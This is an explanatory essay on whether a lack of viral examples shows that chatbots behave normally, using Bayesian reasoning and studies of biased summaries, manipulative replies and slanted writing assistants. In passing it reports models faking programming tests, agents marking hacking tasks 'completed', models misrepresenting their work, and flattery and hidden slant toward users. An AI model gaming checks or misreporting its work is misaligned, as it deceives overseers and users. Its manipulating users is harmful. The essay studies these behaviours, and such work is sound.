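# Does the absence of widely shared examples show that AI models are behaving normally?

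## The argument from silence and what counts as odd behaviour

An argument from silence concludes that something did not happen because nobody recorded it. Historians reason this way when they infer that a period probably had no famine because no chronicle mentions one. People make a similar argument about AI models. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots such as ChatGPT, and many of them post screenshots of the answers. If a model were behaving strangely, the argument goes, examples would be all over the internet, and since they aren't, the model is probably behaving normally.

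The argument from silence appeals partly because most people have few other easy ways to find out how a chatbot behaves. The large language model behind a chatbot learns its behaviour from huge amounts of text and from further training that rewards some answers over others. Nobody writes that behaviour down rule by rule, so even the developer has to watch what the model does to find out how it behaves. Developers test their models before release and outside researchers run their own tests, but most of what a model does takes place in private conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* announced a study of consumer use in 2025 in which automated tools sorted 1.5 million conversations and the researchers read none of the messages. The public mostly sees the conversations that users choose to share.

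### The argument in steps

Written out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The model has a very large number of users.
2. If it behaved oddly, some of those users would notice.
3. Some of the users who noticed would post what they saw, and the clearest examples would spread.
4. No such examples are circulating.
5. So the model is behaving normally.

This argument is a reconstruction of a common line of thought and isn't taken from any particular author. People usually say something more like "we would have heard about it by now". Anyone can check, at least roughly, how many users a model has and whether examples are circulating. But it is an assumption that users would notice odd behaviour and bother to post it.

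The argument from silence can only begin if "silence" is defined narrowly, as the absence of widely shared examples of a given behaviour in a given model over a given period. Nobody in 2026 could claim a general silence about AI misbehaviour. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the website that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superhuman AI, lists many cases, from the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet faking its way through programming tests. New cases keep appearing. In 2026 a reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, mentioned agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that had cheated at a hacking exercise by setting its tasks to "completed". These cases don't rebut someone who cites the lack of posted examples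 as evidence that a particular model has not been slanting its product recommendations since its last update.

"Normally" is also narrow, because it describes what the model does and leaves open why. *If Anyone Builds It* grants that current AIs are helpful, or at least harmless, to most users most of the time, but argues that this tells us little about what drives them. An AI that deeply wants to help would look the same on a typical day as one with stranger aims that happen to line up with helpfulness, so on this view we should look at edge cases. Somebody could accept all of this and still use the argument from silence, because its conclusion is only that the model's outputs are normal.

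### Three kinds of odd behaviour

Odd behaviour here means behaviour that the user or the developer would object to if they saw all of it and understood it. The definition deliberately ignores motive. Another commenter at Redwood Research, who had run into similar trouble with two recent Claude models, asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that cannot assess it accurately. The question is hard, but the answer doesn't affect whether a user would spot the problem. That depends on how much the user has to see before the behaviour becomes noticeable.

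Sometimes a single output is enough to show that a model has misbehaved. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to halve a pancake recipe and it calls her a slur. She and anyone she shows the reply to would need neither expertise nor a second example to see that something had gone wrong. This is a *striking failure*. Deleting a database is also a striking failure, since its owner will soon find out and will not need persuading that it is bad.

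An *aggregate distortion* is a shift in a model's outputs that shows only when someone compares many of them. Suppose thousands of people ask a chatbot to polish their cover letters, and it changes "I led the project" to "I helped lead the project" somewhat more often when the name at the bottom is a woman's. A woman who gets this edit sees a reasonable change, and it may well be one, because the model sometimes softens men's letters in the same way. No single letter shows the distortion, and no user has the many letters from women and men needed to detect it.

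The third kind, the *unseen omission or action*, is something the model leaves out or does where the user isn't looking. For example, a tenant uploads a forty-page lease and asks for a summary of anything unusual. The summary is clear and accurate but omits a clause that lets the landlord raise the rent halfway through the year. To notice the omission, the tenant would have to read the lease herself, which she was trying to avoid. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating, which is on the list at If Anyone Builds It, included changing a test to match the program's faulty output. A programmer who checks only whether the tests pass would think the program works.

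A reader can spot a striking failure in a single output, but can detect an aggregate distortion only by comparing many outputs. Detecting an unseen omission or action requires something outside the output, such as the original document or a log of what the system did.

Some evidence from real use supports sorting behaviour by what the user can perceive. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes using AI models to review ChatGPT conversations for problems. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, the company's published statement of how its models should behave. In those conversations, the AI reviewers flagged some problems that users had described outright, some that showed only in a subtle change of tone, and some that users apparently could not perceive at all. The reviewers make mistakes, so the last group probably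 includes some false alarms, but it would be surprising if they were all false alarms.

The category depends on how a behaviour shows itself more than on its subject. Flattery can fall under two of the headings. If a chatbot calls an obviously hopeless business plan a work of genius, that is a striking failure, and people are more likely to share it because it is funny. Rating every plan slightly better than it deserves is an aggregate distortion. A behaviour can also change category over time, as the tenant's omission does when the rent goes up and it is no longer unseen.

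### Base rate and exposure

The first step of the argument leans on the sheer number of users, and two terms help in saying what that number does. The *base rate* of a behaviour is the share of interactions in which it occurs. *Exposure* is the number of interactions in which it could have occurred, the denominator of that share. Multiplying them gives the number of occurrences to expect:

occurrences = base rate × exposure

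A great many people see how a large chatbot behaves. OpenAI told its developer conference in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. On December 3, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item citing Bloomberg, again put the number above 1.2 billion, with more than 100 million of them paying. Some people may be counted more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so a person who has two accounts or clears their cookies could count twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

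Messages are a better unit than users here, because second accounts inflate the number of users but not the number of messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the main public source on message volume. It reports that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. That is over 2.5 billion a day, or roughly 29,000 a second according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

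At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour that occurs once in a million messages happens about 2,500 times a day, or more than 900,000 times a year.

Any one person would almost never see the same behaviour. The 2025 figures work out at about 26 messages per user per week, and at that rate a typical user would wait more than 700 years to see something that happens once in a million messages. Personal experience ("I use it every day and I've never seen that") is therefore a poor guide to whether a rare behaviour exists.

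Today's numbers are probably higher. If 1.2 billion users write as often as the 700 million did, they send about 4.4 billion messages a day, and the one-in-a-million event happens about 4,400 times a day. Even these figures may be low, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people were sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started. But this is extrapolation, so the mid-2025 count is safer to use.

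But total traffic is often the wrong measure of how many chances a behaviour has to appear. A habit of faking test results can appear only when someone asks for code, and United Nations University reports that programming made up 4.2% of messages in the 2025 study. Other behaviours appear only in personal conversations, in role-playing games or with users in a particular country. BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day* reports about 330 million daily prompts from the United States. Applying the published shares to the daily total gives these rough figures for mid-2025.

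| Where the behaviour could occur | Messages a day | One-in-a-million events a day |
|---|---|---|
| Any ChatGPT message | 2.5 billion | 2,500 |
| Messages from the United States | 330 million | 330 |
| Computer programming | 105 million | 105 |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 48 million | 48 |
| Games and role-play | 10 million | 10 |

Ten events a day is still a lot, but it is 250 times fewer than the headline figure suggests, and a quirk confined to one language would get even less exposure. OpenAI says more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, so an English speaker following the news would never come across a good deal of the traffic.

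Exposure is also lower when a model is new or has few users. A model released this morning has had only a few hours of use. If 200 employees of an insurance firm used a model, at the same 26 messages a week each, a one-in-a-million event would occur about once in four years. For agents, counting actions makes more sense than counting messages, which would badly understate exposure. A single request can set off hours of work with hundreds of separate steps, and something can go wrong at each one.

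The number of occurrences depends on both the base rate and the exposure, so it can rise while the base rate stays the same. The commentator Andy Masley makes this point about reports of people who develop delusions around chatbots. He argues that if a product doubles its users in a few months, it will have twice as many users who are very prone to delusions, and any community of people who think the product is a god will double too. He would not be surprised by a news story revealing that thousands of YouTube users believe God is speaking to them through their video recommendations, because a billion people watch YouTube. Chatbots may not resemble YouTube in this respect, since they answer back, but a count of cases still doesn't give the base rate unless the exposure is also known.

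### Where the argument is often right

The argument from silence is often a good one when the failure is striking and the product is mass-market. If the pancake slur appeared in one in a million messages, a chatbot with ChatGPT's 2025 traffic would insult about 2,500 users a day, or 75,000 in a month. Each of them would know at once what had happened and could prove it with a screenshot, and a single post can be enough to spread the example. For no example to spread that month, practically all 75,000 would have to keep the insult to themselves or post it to people who did not care. That seems unlikely, given how readily people share embarrassing chatbot failures.

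Some people also search for odd behaviour deliberately. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions the pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator, who earned a profile in *TIME* by publishing ways around the restrictions of most new models within hours of their release. And when a mass-market chatbot has misbehaved strikingly, many examples have tended to appear. After Microsoft launched Bing Chat in 2023, users shared so many of its hostile and unhinged replies that one post collecting them, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, kept growing as its author found more. The author included only examples with screenshots and thought they were probably all real, but could not be certain.

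Someone who has seen no reports of a popular chatbot hurling slurs at people who ask for recipes can reasonably conclude that it rarely, if ever, does so.

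## When silence counts as evidence

The verdict on the pancake slur conflicts with a popular motto, "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the wording to 1895, when the geologist Thomas Sheppard credited it to his colleague Dugald Bell. Sheppard was defending the theory that glaciers had carried certain foreign rocks into England. His opponent thought Danish pirates had used the rocks as anchors, and asked where the glacier had left its ridge of debris. Two years later, Bell himself argued from absence against geologists who believed the sea had once covered the land. He objected that so much water would have left traces all over the country, but geologists had found very few.

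Bell's two views are consistent, because a glacier may leave no ridge that survives, but a sea can hardly cover a country without leaving traces. Whether an absence of evidence matters depends on how likely the evidence was to turn up if the event had happened.

### Silence always counts for something

Let H be the hypothesis that a model is odd in some particular way, and let E be the appearance of a widely shared example. Silence is then "not E". Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability after an observation, gives:

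P(H | not E) = P(H) × P(not E | H) / P(not E)

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability that the model is odd before anyone considers the silence, and P(H | not E) is the *posterior*, the probability afterwards. P(not E | H) is the chance of silence if the model is odd. P(not E) is the overall chance of silence, a weighted average of the chances for an odd model and a normal one. If an odd model is more likely than a normal one to produce shared examples, its chance of silence is below that average, so the posterior is lower than the prior.

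The absence of shared examples is evidence that a model is behaving normally whenever an example would have made odd behavior more likely. Under what Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls the "risk principle", a test that could support a hypothesis must also be able to count against it. Anyone who would treat a viral screenshot as a bad sign therefore has to treat the lack of one as a good sign, if only a slight one.

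Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives three conditions for treating a lack of evidence as evidence against a hypothesis. The reasoner must not already be certain, the evidence must be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the reasoner must take account of everything else they know. In his example, a lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend staying in the cabin covers up any tracks, there will be none either way, so their absence shows nothing. It also shows nothing if the person in the cabin never looks for tracks. Similarly, not seeing complaints about a chatbot shows nothing if the forum deletes them or if the person never reads about AI.

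### How large the drop is

Stephens is explicit that his argument gives only the direction of the change. The size is easier to see in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(silence | odd) / P(silence | normal)

The last fraction is a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If silence is almost as probable when a model is odd as when it is normal, the ratio is close to 1 and silence barely changes the odds.

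The philosopher Elliott Sober used this point to explain why the motto survives although it is strictly false. His main example was the search for a fossil intermediate between two living species. Failing to find one is evidence against a common ancestor, but very weak evidence, because the chance of finding one is so small. Brewer reports that Sober thought people see no harm in saying that something makes no difference when it makes only a small one. Suppose an expedition had one chance in a thousand of finding a fossil of an animal if that animal had existed. Finding no fossil would multiply the odds that the animal existed by 0.999.

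Strevens replied that the real problem is that scientists don't agree on how weak the evidence is. If the animal never existed, the expedition is certain to find no fossil of it. If it did exist, the chance of finding none depends on where it lived, how its remains fossilised and where the expedition dug, and scientists will assign different probabilities to all of these. They can agree that finding nothing counts against the animal's existence, but not on whether it means that the animal probably never existed or that nobody has looked nearly hard enough. A fossil would settle the question for everyone, however unlikely the find had been. Strevens therefore reads the motto as a claim about *objective* evidence, the kind whose strength scientists can agree on. He admits that this has a rather extreme consequence, which is that no amount of fruitless digging counts as scientific evidence unless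 it covers all the ground.

People arguing about a chatbot can likewise agree on how heavily it is used and that no examples of abnormal behavior have spread, yet draw opposite conclusions, because one assumes that users would post examples and the other assumes that users wouldn't notice any. Somebody could measure, at least roughly, how likely users are to notice and share such behavior.

Geologists have tried to settle a similar disagreement about rocks that seem to form only when the plates of the earth's crust are moving, and that are missing from long stretches of the geological record. Brewer describes the geologist Robert Stern's argument that the plates moved relatively little between about 1.6 and 1 billion years ago. Evidence of plate movement survives from before and after that period, so evidence from the period itself would presumably have survived too. Somebody could check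 a silent period in an AI model's history the same way, by looking for user posts about similar quirks in the versions before and after. The check assumes that conditions stayed the same, but a catastrophe could have destroyed the rocks from the middle period, and a model's users could have moved from public forums to private company accounts.

Brewer thinks geologists are right to treat such gaps as evidence even when they had little reason to expect traces, because doing so prompts research into the assumptions. That is a good reason to investigate a silence, but it doesn't change how probable the silence was under either hypothesis.

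### Why silence is not a sign of something hidden

People also misread silence as a sign of danger. On February 21, 1942, eleven weeks after Pearl Harbor, California's attorney general, Earl Warren, testified to a congressional committee in San Francisco about the danger of sabotage by people of Japanese descent. California had seen no sabotage and no activity by a "fifth column", a group secretly working for the enemy. In *California Attorney General Earl Warren* (1942), an excerpt from his testimony, Warren calls this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He believed the saboteurs were waiting for a date fixed in advance, as the attackers of Pearl Harbor had.

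Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses the testimony in his essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*. He argues that a disciplined fifth column might well hold back from sabotage, but a fifth column that doesn't exist is even less likely to commit it, so the lack of sabotage made a fifth column less probable. A reader commented that if a lack of sabotage were evidence for a fifth column, an act of sabotage would have to be evidence against one, and nobody in 1942 would have seen it that way.

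Other readers defended Warren by suggesting that he had three possibilities in mind: no saboteurs, a scattering of uncoordinated ones, or an organisation disciplined enough to wait. They were right that uncoordinated saboteurs would probably have struck by February, so the quiet was evidence for a disciplined organisation over uncoordinated saboteurs. But it was at least as strong evidence for there being no saboteurs at all.

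Someone who says a model must be hiding its misbehaviour because nobody has caught it is making Warren's mistake. There would be no reported examples whether the model's misbehaviour was impossible to see or the model didn't misbehave at all, so the lack of examples can't favour the first explanation over the second.

Evidence of hidden misbehaviour has to come from something other than silence. Warren did offer some, according to the official transcript, *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren*. He described county maps that showed Japanese-held land beside airfields, power lines and reservoirs, and argued that coincidence could not explain all of it. This was weak evidence, but the committee could question it, and one congressman asked whether the buyers had simply been shrewd investors. For an AI model, the equivalent would be a test result or a log of the model's actions.

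### "I would have heard about it by now"

Most people who argue from silence don't calculate anything. They think something like "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now", and the philosopher Sanford Goldberg (2011), in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*, made that thought the title of a paper. Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, explains Goldberg's account with the example of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rejects the claim, partly because the newspapers would have reported it. Leaving aside cases where she is right by luck, Victoria knows that there is no war if these conditions hold:

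- Some person or organisation tends to report on matters of this kind.
- That source reliably uncovers and publicises them.
- Enough time has passed for the source to find out and report.
- Victoria has come across no report of a war.
- She would have come across a report if the source had published one.

*Coverage* is how reliably a community's sources would report something of a given kind if it were true. Newspapers cover wars well because they pay reporters to look for them. Chatbot users cover a chatbot's slurs well, even though nobody pays them to look, because slurs are easy to notice. They can't cover a chatbot's slight tendency to tone down women's job application letters, because no single user has enough letters to detect it.

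The time needed also varies. Victoria might expect news of a war within an hour. The tenant whose lease summary left out the rent clause has nothing to report until the rent goes up, which may be months away. The last condition can fail even when coverage is excellent, because a person who reads only English may never come across an example that is famous in Korea.

Goldberg holds that the belief is justified only if Victoria is also sensitive to the social conditions that make good coverage likely, such as the way her community gathers and spreads news. If she is, she can be justified even when, unknown to her, the newspapers are temporarily unable to publish. By this standard, a person who says "we would have heard" about every kind of chatbot behaviour, without considering which kinds users could report, is not justified even if the model is behaving normally.

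Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, combine the conditions about sources and time into one requirement of "epistemic coverage". They add that the evidence must spread beyond whoever first picks it up, as when a field reporter informs a global news agency that national agencies rely on. Where coverage is good enough, they argue, a person who relies on the source will, for a high proportion of claims, have evidence for a claim if and only if it is true. Suppose this principle holds for claims about war. If Victoria has no evidence that Canada has declared war, then Canada hasn't. Since "Canada has not declared war" is true, the same principle implies that she has evidence for it. Within such a domain, lacking good evidence for a claim amounts to having good evidence against it.

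Pedersen and Kallestrup's principle allows for exceptions because sources make mistakes. In 2012, for example, *Der Spiegel* accidentally published an obituary of the elder George Bush while he was still alive. A more serious limit is that the principle has to be established separately for each domain. It is plausible for wars and stadium moves, and perhaps for chatbots that insult people. It is plainly false for a chatbot's unseen omissions, since most of them leave the user with no evidence.

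Bayruns García describes a case in which an inference just like Victoria's goes wrong. Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the 1980s, overhears a co-worker say that the police keep stopping Black drivers in his neighbourhood without a legitimate reason. Jim decides this can't be true, because he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press*. But the co-worker is right. Bayruns García argues that prejudice makes news organisations less likely to uncover and report racial injustice, and that an unjust social structure makes the reports that do exist less likely to reach people like Jim. Jim's mistake is to assume that his newspaper covers this subject as reliably as it may cover baseball.

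The case is invented, but the same thing could happen with AI. If a chatbot gave worse answers to people who write in a minority dialect, the people best placed to notice might have few followers, and others might blame the way they phrased their questions. If technology journalists reported no problem, that would mainly show that it had not affected them.

In *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, Hundleby (2021) treats coverage as a special case of argumentation theorist Douglas Walton's broader idea about when people may close an argument. In conversation, "I would have heard" justifies dismissing a surprising claim with very little discussion. That saves a lot of time with rumours about Canada, but with chatbots it can be self-defeating, because the surprising claim is often itself a report. If a user says that a model has started leaving things out of its summaries, and everyone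 replies that they would have heard about it, the report goes no further, and the next person to notice the problem finds no earlier reports.

Some people rely on experts instead of other users, and think researchers would have spoken up if a model were behaving strangely. *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, a 2026 article in the journal *Analysis*, defends ordinary trust in experts with a conditional much like Goldberg's. How reliable such a conditional is for AI depends on whether experts have tested the model for the behaviour in question.

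Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that under certain conditions, failing to find good arguments for a hypothesis lowers its probability. They warn that a person who counts the missing arguments for a hypothesis but ignores the missing arguments against it will usually have left out relevant evidence. With chatbots, it is mostly fair to count only the missing examples of abnormal behavior, because people rarely post screenshots of ordinary answers, such as a recipe, and the absence of those posts is not evidence either way. But a developer that had audited its model, meaning it had made planned measurements of the model's outputs, and found no slanted product recommendations would have some reason to publish the result. If no such result has been published, its absence is slight evidence that the model is not behaving normally.

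### A formula for the expected number of examples

Coverage of AI behaviour can be put into numbers by extending the earlier formula, occurrences = base rate × exposure. Let N be the exposure, counted in interactions, and r the base rate. Let v be the *visibility*, the probability that one instance ends up as a widely shared example. Then:

expected shared examples = N × r × v

Each interaction produces a shared example with probability r × v, and fails to produce one with probability 1 − r × v. For complete silence, all N interactions have to fail. If they are independent, the chance of that is 1 − r × v multiplied by itself N times, and when r × v is small this is very close to a simpler expression:

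chance of silence = (1 − r × v)^N ≈ e^(−N × r × v)

If the expected number of examples is 10, the chance of seeing none is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If the expected number is only 0.01, the chance is about 99%.

Suppose that a normal model never gives rise to a shared example, so that silence is certain if the model is normal. The likelihood ratio is then just e^(−N × r × v). Take a model with 1 billion interactions, which is less than ten hours of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, and a behaviour that would occur in 1 in 10,000 of them if the model were odd. That makes 100,000 instances. Suppose also that someone starts out 30% confident that the model is odd, a figure chosen only for illustration. After silence, their probability should be:

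0.3 × e^(−N × r × v) / (0.3 × e^(−N × r × v) + 0.7)

The result depends heavily on visibility.

| Visibility of one instance | Expected shared examples | Chance of silence if the model is odd | Probability that it is odd, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.002% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 14% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 90% | 28% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 99% | 29.8% |

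Silence is nearly conclusive evidence in the top row and extremely weak evidence in the bottom row, even though the number of users and the base rate are the same in both. The rows differ in whether users notice the behaviour and bother to post it, so knowing only that a hundred thousand instances would have occurred isn't enough to tell which row applies.

More exposure can make up for low visibility. Over a year at its mid-2025 rate, ChatGPT would handle more than 900 billion messages. Even a visibility of 1 in 10 million would then produce about nine shared examples on average, so a full year of silence would be almost as reassuring as the top row. But this assumes that the behaviour could occur in any message and that the model stayed the same all year. If the behaviour could occur only in programming, which made up 4.2% of messages in the 2025 study, the expected number falls to about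 0.4, and a year of silence lowers a 30% probability only to about 23%. If an update changes the behaviour, silence from before the update is no longer evidence about the current model.

Silence is also evidence only about r × v, the base rate multiplied by visibility. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 interactions and has a visibility of 1 in 10 million produces as many examples as one that occurs once in 10 million interactions and has a visibility of 1 in 10,000. No amount of silence can therefore distinguish a common behaviour that people rarely notice from a rare one that they notice far more often.

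### When nobody knows the visibility

The table is based on a known visibility, but visibility usually isn't known. Suppose the same person thinks that if the model is odd, the oddness is equally likely to be a kind users would see and post, with a visibility of 1 in 10,000, or a kind nobody would ever see. Their 30% then splits into 15% for each kind.

| Hypothesis | Before silence | After silence |
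|---|---|---|
| The model is normal | 70% | 82% |
| It is odd in a way people would see | 15% | almost 0% |
| It is odd in a way nobody would see | 15% | 18% |

Silence nearly rules out visible oddness, whose probability goes to the other two hypotheses in proportion to what they already had. The total probability of oddness falls from 30% to about 18%. The probability of *unseen* oddness rises slightly, but only because visible oddness is nearly ruled out. The rise doesn't support Warren, because unseen oddness is 15/70 as probable as normality, the same as before the silence.

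Silence has halved the odds that the models are behaving oddly, and it can't lower them further. Ten times as many users, or ten more years without an example, would leave the probability at about 18%, because there would still be a 50% chance that any oddness is invisible. In general, if q is the probability that any oddness would be invisible, the likelihood ratio can't fall below q. Silence can lower a 30% probability to about 4% if q is 10%, but only to about 28% if q is 90%.

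The right way to handle this uncertainty is to calculate the chance of silence separately for each possible visibility and then average those chances. If the visibility might be zero, that possibility soon accounts for most of the result. Averaging the two visibilities first and putting that average into the formula gives a badly wrong answer. The average of 1 in 10,000 and zero is 1 in 20,000, which yields five expected examples and a posterior of about 0.3%, roughly a sixtieth of the correct figure.

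For a striking failure, such as a slur, q (the probability that no examples would be widely shared even if the model had the problem) is close to zero, so silence can be strong evidence that the model doesn't have it. For an aggregate distortion, q may be close to one. Silence then adds very little, and people who cite it are relying almost entirely on their prior. They may still be right that the model is normal if they had good reasons to think so beforehand.

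### When the assumptions fail

Independence is probably the least realistic assumption. Odd behaviour tends to cluster, because some people use a model in ways that trigger it repeatedly. Suppose the 100,000 instances happen to just 1,000 people, 100 times each, and each person has one chance in 10,000 of producing a widely shared example, however often they see the behaviour. The expected number of examples drops from 10 to 0.1, and the posterior after silence rises from 0.002% to 28%. Clustering can also produce more examples than the formula predicts, because a person who sees the same odd phrase a hundred times may recognise a pattern that a hundred people seeing it once each would miss.

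Publicity can also make instances depend on each other. Once one example has spread, other users know what to look for, so visibility rises. Many posts can therefore follow a long silence even if the model hasn't changed. An estimate of the chance of silence should use the visibility before any example has spread.

The formula can also be wrong for a particular person, because it counts the examples that spread rather than the ones that person sees. If someone would see only one in ten of the widely shared examples, the expected number falls from ten to one, and the posterior is 14%. If they follow no source that would carry any of them, seeing no examples is not evidence that the models are behaving normally. Interactions from the past few days may also have to be left out, because reports take time to spread.

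False reports need not weaken silence as evidence. Suppose pranksters would produce two fake examples on average about any popular model, whether it is odd or normal. Complete silence then becomes less likely by the same factor under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio doesn't change. The fakes do weaken the evidence from examples. Without fakes, a single example would prove that the behaviour exists, as a fossil does for Strevens's animal. With two fakes expected, learning that at least one example is circulating would raise the probability of oddness from 30% to only about 33%, even if an odd model would produce ten real ones.

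## Whether users notice distorted answers

Visibility depends on how likely a user is to notice an instance of the behaviour and how likely a noticed instance is to become a widely shared example. Some experiments come close to measuring how many people notice aggregate distortions and unseen omissions. Researchers slant a chatbot or a writing assistant, let people use it, and then ask them whether anything seemed biased.

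### What a user needs in order to notice

To notice that an answer is distorted, a user needs something to compare it with. Suppose a man asks a chatbot which of two health insurance plans would suit him, and its answer leans towards the more expensive one. Ideally he would compare it with the answer an undistorted version of the model would have given, but nobody has ever produced that answer. If he asks again, he will get different wording from the same distorted model. If he asks another company's chatbot and it recommends the cheaper plan, he still won't know which chatbot is wrong.

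A user normally sees one answer to one question, with no other answers to compare it to. This is the main reason a distortion can affect millions of people without any of them noticing it.

Users may also need access to what the model left out. The tenant with the forty-page lease could have read it herself, but a chatbot that searches the web and recommends three hotels usually doesn't list the hotels it passed over.

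Even users who have the original document mostly check an answer against it only when something looks wrong or the stakes are high.

Experts can sometimes notice a distorted answer by comparing it with what they already know. A tax accountant will spot bad tax advice, but most people who ask for tax advice aren't accountants. On matters of opinion, everyone has some ideas of their own, though an assistant may displace them. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI, found that they shift from recalling their own ideas to evaluating and elaborating on the ones the AI presents. A person who writes this way probably has fewer independent thoughts to compare with the AI's suggestions.

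### Summaries that change the tone

Summaries are convenient for measuring distortion because they can be compared with the original text. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa, Somane and colleagues at the University of California San Diego had language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 transcripts of news interviews. Another model labelled every original and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted how often the label changed.

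*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025) found that six models changed the tone in an average of 26.42% of cases. An early version of the paper reported 21.86% for four models. The average rose because the two newer models added later both changed the tone more often than most of the original four. All six are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the rate for current chatbots could be quite different.

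In one example, a customer called a Samsung tablet fun and useful, praised its apps, complained about its storage and battery, and finally returned it. GPT-3.5's summary covered the good points in one clause and devoted the rest to the faults. The labelling model rated the review neutral and the summary negative. A shopper who saw only the summary would find nothing odd about it, and the summary may be fair, since the customer did return the tablet.

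Researchers can also lack a comparison. One of the paper's peer reviewers argued that a shift in tone can be reasonable editing and that the study had no human summaries to compare with the models'. Alessa and colleagues conceded that they couldn't say whether the models were worse than people. The labels are also imperfect, since the labelling model agreed with customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its errors on a review and on the summary were unrelated, they could make the label change in up to about 15% of cases where the tone hadn't changed. The published rates of change on the Amazon reviews were between 14.5% and 16% for three of the original four models. The errors are probably related, which would make false changes rarer, but the true rates could still be well below the published ones.

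The team then tested whether a changed tone affects what people buy. In the study, described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them. Summary readers said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for readers of the originals. That gap of 32 percentage points means summary readers were about 1.6 times as likely to say so, not "32% more likely" as the university describes it. They would also pay 4.5% more.

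These figures show the effect of badly distorted summaries rather than typical ones, because the researchers chose cases in which the summary had turned a neutral or negative review positive. In the early version of the paper, only about 4% of review summaries did that, and the most common change was from positive to neutral.

The people who read a summary never saw the original review, so they couldn't have known that the tone had changed. In real life, a buyer who read an overly positive summary might find out that the headphones were disappointing, but would probably blame the manufacturer or the reviewers. When a summary is too negative, the shopper doesn't buy the headphones and never learns that they were good.

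### Manipulative replies next to neutral ones

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people for 60 to 90 minutes each about 11 scenarios based on real incidents. In every scenario, participants saw two replies to the same request, one with a manipulative tactic and one without, which is a comparison users normally lack. The interviewer then asked whether the chatbot was being manipulative or deceptive.

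The 34 participants recognised about 7.5 of the 11 tactics on average, though one recognised only two and others recognised them all. Thirty-one objected when a chatbot slipped Amazon products into advice about lighting for better sleep, and 29 objected when one posed as a licensed counsellor. But only 19 recognised padding when a chatbot gave a needlessly long answer about a simple coding bug, and only 17 recognised excessive flattery.

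People who missed a tactic often mistook it for ordinary help. They expected chatbots to be polite, so flattery seemed like good manners and padding seemed like thoroughness. Others were focused on whether the reply answered the question, or trusted the chatbot more than themselves. In the flattery scenario, the chatbot guessed at the user's intelligence, and one woman who knew little about AI said she would have believed she was in the top 1–2%.

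In another scenario the chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. One participant found the praise "heart-warming" until she read the neutral reply and began to wonder whether stopping was a mistake. Without the neutral reply, she would apparently have had no complaint.

People probably notice distorted answers less often in everyday use than they did in these interviews. Most participants were in their early twenties, many were studying computing or design, and the interviewer's question gave all of them a reason to be suspicious. However, real users talk to the same chatbot for months and may come to recognise its habits. Some participants had spotted a tactic because they had met it before. One remembered ChatGPT giving her links that didn't match their descriptions.

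### Writing assistants that take sides

Experiments on writing assistants test whether people notice slant under more natural conditions, because participants see only the slanted version. The earliest large one, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed its model, GPT-3, to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

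Independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side. Participants who used the assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue for that side in their posts. The assistant also seems to have changed some participants' minds. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the assistant that favoured social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

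The researchers then asked participants whether the suggestions had been reasonable and balanced. Only 10% of those who already shared the assistant's opinion said no, compared with 30% of those who held the opposite opinion. More than half of the people in that second group called the suggestions balanced. This question measures noticing imperfectly, since someone might see that every suggestion points the same way and still think them reasonable. But participants were no better at noticing the effect on themselves. About 20% of those who disagreed with the assistant and 34% of those who agreed with it thought it had influenced their argument.

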